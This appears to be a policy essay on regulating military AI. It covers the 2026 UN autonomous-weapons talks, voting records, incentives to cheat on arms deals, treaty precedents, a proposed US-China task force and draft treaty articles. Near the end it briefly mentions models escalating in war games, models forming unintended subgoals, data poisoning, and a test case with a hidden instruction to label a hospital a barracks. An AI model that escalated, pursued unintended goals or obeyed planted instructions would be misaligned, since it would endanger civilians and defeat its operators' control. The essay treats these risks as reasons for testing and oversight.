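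The parties could not agree even to this, and shortly before five on Saturday morning they settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, by consensus, within two years. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews reported that the expert group will write the instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

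The new mandate goes further than the old one by allowing the group to write the instrument itself. Since 2023 its task had been to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding agreement "is still open; it's not closed". That is true, but Russia and the United States will have the same veto in 2028 as in 2026. Either could block the text or accept it only if it stays voluntary.

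The procedural fight also kept the parties from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols. Nakamitsu called this "very unfortunate" at a time of increasing conflict, according to Africanews. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that on the last day Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because the conference had excluded several states that are not parties from the negotiations.

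Diplomats disagree about whether Russia alone is to blame. Some told the *Guardian* that the Russians had not acted in good faith and that the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's summary. Another told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

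Good evidence supports Meyer's view. In early October, Washington had proposed a five-year process to develop a non-binding instrument. According to Antena 3, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, all of which are developing AI-based weapons, also argued for a non-binding agreement. If Russia had given way, the seven states would probably have won the word "negotiate", but these governments would have opposed them as soon as they asked for a binding text. The consensus rule hid this opposition because Russia's objection was enough to block agreement, so the other governments didn't need to object.

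### How many states want a treaty?

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions aren't binding, but the votes show roughly how many states support a proposal. Members vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and usually again in the full Assembly in December.

In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather views on the subject. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The Assembly adopted a later version, resolution 80/57, on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

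On 29 October 2026 the First Committee called for negotiations on rules, by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The opponents this time were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The tally had barely changed in three years, though the resolution now called for much more.

A state could vote for this resolution without supporting a treaty. After the conference, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument", and an instrument can be voluntary. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye did not vote against the resolution, and three weeks later in Geneva they were arguing for a non-binding agreement.

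Support for binding rules seems to be closer to 100 states. More than 100 called for new law at the conference, according to Antena 3. In September, Brazil had asked for binding rules on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria had done the same for the African countries, Excélsior reported. On 22 October another group of 50 countries, including France, called it "urgent" to establish human control over the use of force, but a government can call for that without wanting a treaty. In Geneva, France sought support for a mix of binding provisions and voluntary measures.

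The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate resolution on military AI in general, which is broad enough to include target-ranking software, planning tools and advice to commanders. The First Committee approved the 2025 version on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and then sent it to the full Assembly for final approval.

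States then held informal exchanges in June 2026, which the United States reportedly did not attend. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) presents the UN discussions as a new forum on governance and norms for military AI. On 30 October the First Committee approved the next version of the resolution with 171 votes in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026).

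The 2026 text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, but a dialogue can end without producing any document. States do not appear to have created a working group on military AI, which would have given them a mandate to fulfil and a report to agree on.

The resolution that comes closest to addressing generative AI therefore has the most votes but a very weak process behind it. That weakness probably helped it win votes, since a government gives up nothing by agreeing to talk. In 2025 a resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demanded human control, won only 115 votes in the same committee, with 44 abstentions.

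### The positions behind the votes

The United States prefers a non-binding text. In 2021 its delegation argued that such a text would help clarify what international law requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. In 2023 it neither opposed the autonomous weapons resolution nor abstained on it, but its position has hardened since.

Washington also distrusts the UN as a regulator of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a panel of 40 scientists to study AI's impacts and risks, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She added that her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of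 artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel can only advise, so the United States would presumably object even more to a treaty body with inspectors.

Russia maintains that humanitarian law already regulates autonomous weapons, as The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports. Russian and American diplomats have found common ground here despite the war in Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine reports that in September the two delegations spent about 15 hours editing a draft in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. An equivalent requirement for decision-support systems would have covered the officer in the warehouse example.

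China says that it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", which commits it to very little. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in both 2023 and 2026. It has said for years that it could accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify. For example, it defines them as weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched. As long as Russia and the United States block a treaty, China can look open to one without being bound by it.

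India voted against the 2023 resolution. It has long argued that a binding instrument would be premature and that the CCW is the right forum because the main military powers belong to it. India has to plan for conflict with both China and Pakistan, so it would give up more than it gained by joining a treaty that China stayed out of. India was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2026. It holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and has argued that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Like the United States, it has not joined Additional Protocol I, so a new treaty could impose duties on it that most other states already have.

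The treaty's supporters argue mainly that it is urgent. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Meyer said in Geneva. Some also make a moral case. Egypt's representative told the First Committee in 2023 that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

Campaigners see the consensus rule as the obstacle. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule and calls a treaty negotiation with a deadline "the only credible way" to respond. Her colleague Bonnie Docherty rejected the American five-year plan and said states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

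Supporters of the rule reply that it keeps the military powers in the negotiations, and that these powers are more likely to obey terms they have accepted. This defence is reasonable when those powers want some agreement, but much weaker when one of them would rather have none.

### Why a state might break a deal it likes

Two governments can both want limits and still fail to keep them. Suppose two rivals agree not to let software propose more targets than their officers can properly check. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the incentives. In each pair, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B.

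| | B restrains itself | B secretly breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A secretly breaks the deal** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If nobody can detect a breach, A does better by cheating, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

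Now suppose that B keeps the deal and has a chance *p* of detecting A's breach. Detection ends the restraint on both sides, which leaves A with 1. A's average result from cheating is 4 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the deal gives A 3, so A does better by keeping it when *p* is more than one third.

A one-in-three chance of detection sounds achievable, but the threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If secretly breaking the deal would win a war and is worth 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 7 in 9, or about 78%. False accusations also raise the threshold. With the original numbers, if an honest state runs a 25% risk that a mistaken accusation will end the deal, honesty is worth only 2.5 on average, and the chance of detection has to exceed one half.

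Fear of what happens without a deal has the opposite effect. If unrestrained competition is worth −5 instead of 1 because it could lead to an accidental war, a detection chance above 1 in 9 is enough. The evidence on escalation matters to diplomacy partly because governments that found it convincing would accept a treaty with weaker inspections.

The example also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to open competition, but a state that expects to win the competition may not. If A values an unrestricted race at 3.5, it will refuse to sign even if inspectors could detect every breach. Lovelace's speech suggests that Washington may prefer competition, since she called the United States the world leader in AI and said that it would do all it could to accelerate innovation. Better verification would not persuade such a government to sign. The government would have to become less confident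 of winning or more afraid of an accident.

Unlike the players in this game, real states deal with many rivals at once, and their leaders change and disagree. They also care about their reputation and the law, which gives some of them reasons not shown in the table to keep a promise. But the example still explains why governments that sincerely dislike an arms race can stay in one.

### Two ways round the veto

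States can't vote to abolish the CCW's consensus rule, because that decision would itself need consensus, but they can take the subject to another forum.

One way around a consensus requirement is to ask the General Assembly to adopt a treaty by vote. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was adopted this way. A UN conference finished negotiating it in March 2013 but needed consensus to adopt it, and Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty entered into force at the end of 2014.

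This worked quickly because the blocking states were isolated and the text was already complete. The United States voted for the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it. Russia, China and India abstained, though China joined in 2020. There is no instrument on autonomous weapons yet, and the United States is one of the states opposing binding rules. If the expert group finished a good text by 2028 and Russia alone rejected it, the Arms Trade Treaty would be a promising model.

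The Assembly could also vote to start negotiations itself. It did this in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the negotiators finished in July 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

The other way is for willing governments to negotiate a stand-alone treaty outside the UN. After the CCW agreed only on weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited like-minded states to write a complete ban. They signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months later. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in February 2007, and negotiators adopted that treaty 15 months later. Besides being fast, this approach made it easier to refuse exceptions. During the landmine talks the United States asked for an exception for Korea, and the other states refused. The United States could have insisted on it in the CCW, but in these talks its only option was to leave, and it did.

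The leading military powers did not join the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. For a time, the stigma created by the bans restrained even the United States, which largely stopped using both weapons. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, and several European states have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. The stigma weakened once governments faced a war in which they thought the weapons would help.

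A stand-alone treaty on generative AI would start in a weaker position. Investigators can photograph a landmine's victims and fragments, but outsiders can't see any trace of a target list, so it is hard to shame states for using software when nobody can prove they used it. Many middle-ranking military powers would probably stay out too if Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye still preferred a voluntary agreement.

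Such a treaty might still influence the market, because most armed forces will buy or rent their models rather than train them. If fifty defence ministries all had to demand the same tests and records, suppliers would have a reason to provide them. But American and Chinese companies could sell a compliant version abroad and an unrestricted one at home, so the treaty would not constrain the two armed forces that matter most.

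### The one weapon they banned in time

In October 1995 the CCW's parties agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol, which has no inspectors. Campaigners now want the same kind of early agreement for autonomous weapons.

Agreement is also rare. According to Antena 3, the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years. That is correct if we exclude a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, which limits the damage after a war but doesn't restrict which weapons states can use.

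Blinding lasers were an unusually easy case. The idea of blinding soldiers for life horrified military officers as well as the public, and armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armed forces kept the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs. On the scale used in the numerical example, secretly keeping such a weapon might be worth 3.1, compared with 3 for honesty. A detection chance of about 5% would then be enough to make cheating worth less than honesty on average.

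Target-ranking software differs from blinding lasers on almost every point. Armed forces already use it and value it highly. A ban on models "specifically designed" to propose targets would miss most of the models used for that purpose, because companies design them for general use. Few people are as horrified by a ranked list of targets as by a weapon that blinds people.

Consensus might work for a narrower rule that requires the leading powers to give up little. The closest equivalent to the ban on blinding lasers may be a ban on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. The United States, Britain, France and China have publicly said that people will keep control of that decision, so they would lose much less by accepting this ban than by accepting limits on the software that finds their targets.

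## Could a joint task force of leading states begin the work?

A small task force of leading military powers could usefully begin the technical work on a treaty. The states with the most advanced military AI would send officers, lawyers and engineers to draft common terms, compare test methods and resolve incidents, before a wider treaty or alongside one. No such body appears to exist. The closest proposal would leave out China, while finance and trade officials lead the AI talks that include it.

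### A task force of allies

Jagtiani and Sabatino (2024), in *G7-led Principles for Military AI Governance*, called for a "mission-oriented task force" of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) that would expire after a year. It would first define military AI broadly enough to include logistics and decision-making as well as target selection. Members would then agree on which risks to regulate, and could assess how particular uses affect civilian harm and human control. Companies, engineers and civil society would advise them, and selected partner governments could attend.

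The G7 has some advantages. According to Jagtiani and Sabatino, its members accounted for almost 55% of world defence spending in 2023, and they had already agreed on general AI principles through the Hiroshima process, though without specific language on defence. But only four of the seven had a national strategy for military AI. At their summit in Apulia in June 2024, G7 leaders recognised the need for a framework on military AI and encouraged states to endorse the existing political commitments, but they did not create the task force.

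The proposal's main weakness is its membership. The most dangerous misunderstandings would arise between rivals, and all the G7 states are allies. The Pentagon already hosts a similar group, the AI Partnership for Defense, in which more than a dozen friendly countries have discussed responsible military AI since 2020. Jagtiani and Sabatino also want to limit access to relevant technology for states that don't follow the group's principles. Beijing would probably see that as another export control and have little reason to adopt the principles.

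### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but no second round followed. The two governments started again in September 2026, during trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it.

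During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the announcement, which differ slightly. The White House promised another exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised one "in November 2026". The American text also uses "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI", so a task force drafting a common glossary would first have to agree on what to call the technology.

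It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. No public confirmation that they met seems to have appeared by early December, though that doesn't show they cancelled.

The planned agenda was mostly about the models themselves. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad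 Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The September announcements don't mention military uses, so a government could not tell from them whether the channel was meant for incidents such as a malfunctioning military drone.

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the commitment in several ways that aren't equivalent. In one version, humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover the approval of every target, while the second might require only that a person order the campaign, leaving software free to choose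 all the targets. Ten seconds of involvement, like that of the officer in the warehouse example, would satisfy even the first version.

The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention armed forces. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is a political commitment at most, and the two governments may not agree on what they committed to.

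American and Chinese officers do meet in other forums. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November. A second working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum on accident prevention, but differing views within the US administration have slowed it. It is unclear whether any of this covers AI. The quickest way to start a task force might be to bring some of these officers, along with military lawyers, into the AI dialogue, which already has testing methods on its agenda.

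### A commission that worked in secret

The best historical model is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to handle problems under their first strategic arms agreements. These were the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both sides expected disputes about what the other was building.

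Each government appointed a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted. The American team included military officers and officials from the diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could request an extra session. Its rules kept proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. It had no judge and took no votes, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

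Much of the commission's work was practical. Under the interim agreement, the Soviet Union could put new missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers on land, so in 1974 the commission agreed on exactly what counted as dismantling. In 1976 the Soviet side admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 launchers. It promised to finish by June and accepted an American demand that no more replacement submarines begin sea trials until then. It kept both promises. The Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. Secrecy probably helped in such cases, because a government could admit a mistake without being publicly accused of cheating.

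The commission did much less well where the negotiators had left a term undefined. The interim agreement restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never agreed on how large a heavy missile was. When the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, which was much bigger than the missile it replaced, American critics called it a violation. The Soviets replied that they had never accepted the American definition, and the commission could not supply one itself.

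It also failed when one side was determined to deny a breach. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviets claimed it was for tracking objects in space. Years of meetings did not change their position, and they admitted the violation only in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had transformed Soviet foreign policy.

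A task force on military AI would start with two disadvantages compared with the commission. It would have no agreed rules to apply, whereas the commission applied an existing treaty. It also couldn't rely on satellites, which let both governments photograph silos and radars but can't show what prompts a military gives its AI systems. The task force could do more good by settling the AI equivalents of "heavy", such as what counts as human approval of a target, and should not begin by judging whether its members are behaving well.

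### A mandate for the first year

The United States and China would both have to be members, because a group missing either one could not address the most important rivalry. They could chair it together and invite Britain, France, Russia, India and South Korea, which all have advanced armed forces and large AI programmes or ambitions. Two more seats could rotate among countries that mostly buy military AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross could advise on the law. With nine members, the group would be small enough to draft a text together.

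Members should not have to agree on every word. If a member rejected a definition, the report could include that member's alternative next to the majority's. Objections would then be recorded without blocking the report, which would remove much of the power that the consensus rule gives a single state. The objecting state would also find this more acceptable than losing a vote, because the report would not be binding.

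A possible timetable looks like this:

| Months | Work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Define decision-support systems, human approval and reportable incidents | A glossary in the members' languages, with disagreements marked |
| 4–6 | Run identical tests on publicly available models | A common test method |
| 7–9 | Rehearse invented malfunctions and false alarms | A standard incident form and a list of contacts |
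| 10–12 | Turn the results into treaty language | A public report with draft annexes |

*Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (Argüello, 2026) includes several of these items in a proposed cooperation package open to all states. Argüello argues that governments can begin with exercises and other non-sensitive practices without revealing military capabilities. She also calls for shared terminology, because states without it will misunderstand each other.

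The joint tests could use any model that both sides can download, with invented crises written in each member's language. Engineers would have to agree on how many times to repeat each question. If a model recommends a strike in 2% of its answers, the chance of seeing at least one such answer is about 18% with ten repetitions (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18) and about 95% with 150. A rule that only required armed forces to "test" their models would allow either number.

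The incident work would need more privacy. Members could follow the old commission's example and discuss real malfunctions in private, while publishing the form they use and the lessons that don't identify a system. The glossary and test method should be public from the first draft, since other states will eventually have to decide whether to accept them.

### From two members to a treaty

The draft agreement on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues is one example of how such cooperation might grow in stages. The coalition would find existing AI chips through police work and intelligence, and track new ones through the few companies that produce them. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, which could later reduce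 the number of inspections. The American-Chinese council in charge could also later admit other states with particular influence over AI development.

A military task force could borrow this approach without adopting the ban on superintelligence:

1. The United States and China exchange contacts and definitions.
2. They test public models together and admit other members.
3. Each member declares the kinds of military work for which it uses AI, without naming the systems.
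4. The members accept legal duties, with whatever checks the earlier work has shown to be practical.

This order lets each side see the other deliver before it gives up much itself. If China submits no test results in the second step, the United States can stop before it declares anything. The comparison with Scher and colleagues is weaker for the last two steps, because inspectors can count chips, but a declaration about target-ranking software would be hard to confirm.

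The group would then have to take its results to other states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a good precedent. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it, and filled it in five months later. Countries without nuclear weapons won several changes, including a duty to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

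Members of an AI task force could do the same on a smaller scale. If they started in early 2027, they could finish in time to submit their definitions as a working paper to the CCW's expert group, which has until 2028 to develop an instrument. Any party can submit a paper without the others' consent. The CCW could use the parts about autonomous weapons, but the material on target lists and crisis advice would have to go to the General Assembly's dialogue on military AI, or to a new treaty conference if states agreed to hold one. The test method could become a technical annex to a framework convention.

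### Who would object?

Governments excluded from the task force could fairly complain that a few states were writing rules for everyone else. Argüello warns that states that buy or license military AI may depend on foreign suppliers without being able to audit them. The most advanced powers might write a test standard that their own companies already met, and leave out the buyer's right to inspect a product. The G7 proposal would give excluded states even more reason to worry, because it links technology access to rules they did not write.

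The rotating seats and public drafts would help, but they wouldn't fully resolve this complaint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that outsiders can improve a text that two superpowers wrote, but also how long resentment can last. India still refuses to join because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons that it forbids to everyone else. An AI task force should avoid that mistake by giving its own members the same duties as later parties.

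China may also prefer a wider forum. On 25 November its foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart supported stronger multilateral governance of military AI and an appropriate role for the UN, according to World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理*. A small drafting group would fit that position only if its work went to the UN afterwards. Washington distrusts the UN on AI, so the two chairs might disagree about where to send the report before drafting begins.

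Sceptics will also doubt that rivals would share anything useful. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Bessent himself said that American companies needed to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models. Knowing how a model fails helps an engineer attack it, so neither side will share test results for its best military systems.

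This would make a task force useless for inspecting those systems, but the first-year programme could still be useful because the officers would be comparing definitions and testing models that anyone can download. Argüello argues that cooperation on nuclear risks has often rested on shared interests more than trust. The Standing Consultative Commission supports her point, since its American and Soviet members agreed on how to dismantle launchers while their countries were preparing for nuclear war with each other.

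Supporters of a treaty worry instead that governments will point to the task force whenever someone asks for binding rules. Recent experience gives some support to this worry. Washington appears to have suspended work under its Political Declaration, and the 2024 Geneva dialogue did not lead to a second meeting. A state that wanted to delay a treaty could cite the experts' progress each year and renew their mandate.

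The best protection is the expiry date that Jagtiani and Sabatino suggest, together with a duty to publish whatever exists on the last day. Governments could still extend the deadline, but they would have to do so publicly, with the unfinished report available to read. Meanwhile, the CCW and the General Assembly should continue their own work, because if they waited for the task force, its slowest member would delay them all.

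Whether to include Russia is the hardest membership question. Including it might bring the tactics that paralysed the Geneva conference into a much smaller group. But leaving it out would exclude a major nuclear power that is fighting a war in which both sides use AI. The Korea Times mentions a recent joint statement in which the American, Chinese and Russian leaders addressed nuclear risk reduction, so the three can at least agree on a joint text. A sensible compromise would be to invite Russia from the start but let the others begin without it. The report could record objections without needing consensus, so Russia could not stop the work by disagreeing.

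Even an American-Chinese agreement would be too narrow to limit the development of the most powerful models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. A glossary or an incident form, by contrast, is useful to the first two countries that adopt it, even if nobody else does.

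## What should the treaty cover, forbid and require?

The treaty should apply to any AI that armed forces use in decisions about force, whatever kind of model it contains. It should ban a few uses, require tests and records for the rest, and hold each state responsible for the companies that supply it. Defining the treaty's scope by how AI is used fits the danger best, but makes violations hard for outsiders to detect.

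### Choosing a definition

A treaty limited to "generative models" would regulate the wrong things. It would cover a clerk drafting a leave roster on GenAI.mil but miss Lavender, which according to *+972* gave people in Gaza a numerical score and wrote no text. A supplier could also replace a model that writes "strike the warehouse first" with one that prints a number beside each building, and claim that the new model isn't generative. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, doubts that states can usefully ban AI techniques, because a technique either has civilian uses too or doesn't match any identifiable harm.

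Maas would instead define systems by their capabilities, or what they can do. That is closer to the danger, but capabilities have to be tested, and results in the war games changed a lot with the language and the instructions. The definition would also cover the thousands of civilian users of any general-purpose model that can plan an air raid.

Compute is easier to count but a poor guide to military risk. Llama 2 Chat, one of the models that escalated in the 2024 war game, has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about two trillion word fragments. At six operations per weight per fragment, its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁴ in the superintelligence draft. A fixed limit would also miss more risky models as training methods improve.

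A definition by use could read:

> Article 1. This treaty applies when a party's armed forces, intelligence agencies or contractors use machine-learning software to control a weapon, to choose, rank or verify targets, to estimate harm to civilians, or to advise on the threat or use of force or on the alert level of the party's forces.

The term "machine-learning" excludes artillery calculators and older homing weapons such as the Harpy. The text has to include intelligence agencies because some of them carry out strikes themselves. The last few words cover advice given before a war starts.

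| System | Generative models | Training compute above 10²⁴ | Article 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini drafting leave rosters | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Lavender | Not covered | Almost certainly not covered | Covered |
| Llama 2 ranking targets | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Language model translating an intercepted call | Covered | Depends on the model | Unclear |

Translation is the hard case for a definition based on use. Suppose a model mistranslates "the guests arrive tonight" as "the fighters arrive tonight", and an analyst adds the house to a target file. Although the model didn't choose the target, its mistake may determine whether the house is attacked. But if Article 1 covered all intelligence work, it would cover most of the six million pages that Maven processes each day. Negotiators could compromise by applying the duty to keep records to a translation or summary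 only once someone cites it as evidence for a target.

This definition should age better than the others because armies will still choose targets when today's models are obsolete. But the same model on the same server can write a situation report and rank targets an hour later. Even the developer may not know which task it is doing, and a foreign inspector would start with less information than the developer. In a lawsuit over the Pentagon's use of Claude, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model.

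### Four bans

> Article 2. A party shall not:
>
> (a) carry out an attack unless a person has decided what it may hit, where and when, has examined the evidence for any target that software proposed, and could have refused;
>
> (b) use a system whose effects the party cannot anticipate and limit;
>
> (c) use an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets;
>
> (d) forge a ceasefire, a surrender or a peace offer in another government's name.

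A ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human decision belongs with the rules for crises.

Ban (a) is included because someone must be accountable for an attack, and because models make mistakes that a person might catch. Boulanin warns that a model in a weapon could misread a spoken order and send a drone into territory it was supposed to avoid, or miss a surrender because its training data lacked the language or the gestures. The ban would still allow a ship's crew to switch on automatic missile defence for an hour, since the crew decides what the guns may hit, where and when. It would rule out both the warehouse example, where the officer never opened the evidence, and the launch of the forty drones from a list that nobody had checked.

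Armed forces will object that checking each target slows them down. At the American pace in Iran, about 340 targets a day, ten minutes of checking per target would take 57 hours of work a day, or roughly seven officers on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a campaign of that size, though urgent targets would need a shorter check and some targets need far more than ten minutes. A minimum time would fit better in a technical annex, as a warning sign for investigators, than in the treaty itself, because officers would learn to let the required time pass without checking. The political obstacle is larger than the practical one, since Russia and the United States removed a similar requirement from the autonomous weapons text in September.

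Ban (b) restores the rule on unforeseeable effects that states dropped at the same session. It concerns effects, so it would not outlaw every language model just because nobody can predict exactly what one will write. If a model plans a drone's route and separate, simple software keeps the drone inside a ten-kilometre box and brings it home after an hour, the crew can limit the effects without predicting the plan. Without that box, the drone would violate the ban. Boulanin worries that a model may develop subgoals its commander never intended, which is a good reason to keep the limits outside the model.

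The ICRC proposed ban (c) mainly to protect fighters who are wounded or surrendering. If an officer approves a list of people, that list would fall under ban (a) instead.

Ban (d) would be new law. In March 2022 a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The law of war allows many tricks, including false orders, so the video alone probably did not break it. Fake surrender orders should still be forbidden, because soldiers who have seen several fake surrenders may shoot at troops who are really surrendering. The ban has to stay narrow to have any chance, because it is difficult to prove who made a video and intelligence agencies would want to keep the option of using them.

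### Duties before and during use

> Article 3. Before using a covered system, and again after each change of model, a party shall review its legality and test it in the form its forces will use. The party shall train the operators, record the system's advice and what people did with it, and be able to switch the system off at any time.

The legal review extends Article 36 to software that only gives advice, which some governments say is outside it today.

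A requirement to test each new model would not be very demanding, because the Pentagon already does this. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate every new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. A deployed Claude model doesn't change on its own. Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it, so the treaty could clearly define when testing is required.

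Prompts are harder, because even a short edit can change the advice, and a unit may edit its standing instructions every week. Full testing after each edit would be impractical, but a headquarters could rerun a fixed set of cases automatically. To be 95% confident that a system makes a given mistake less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 varied cases in a row without that mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Most of the 100,000 custom agents on the Pentagon's platform would never need this testing, provided they only do paperwork.

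Battle plans can't be graded against a list of correct answers, so the test cases should check for specific failures. Testers could give the model a file whose newest photograph of the warehouse is a month old and check whether the output mentions the date. Boulanin also warns that enemies could poison training data or manipulate a model through its inputs, so another case might include a captured document with a hidden instruction to label a hospital as a barracks.

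Training should measure people in a similar way. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. In exercises, instructors could slip false entries into target lists and count how many each officer approves. An officer who approves most of them shouldn't be allowed to approve real targets. Using live lists for this would be reckless, because someone might act on a false entry.

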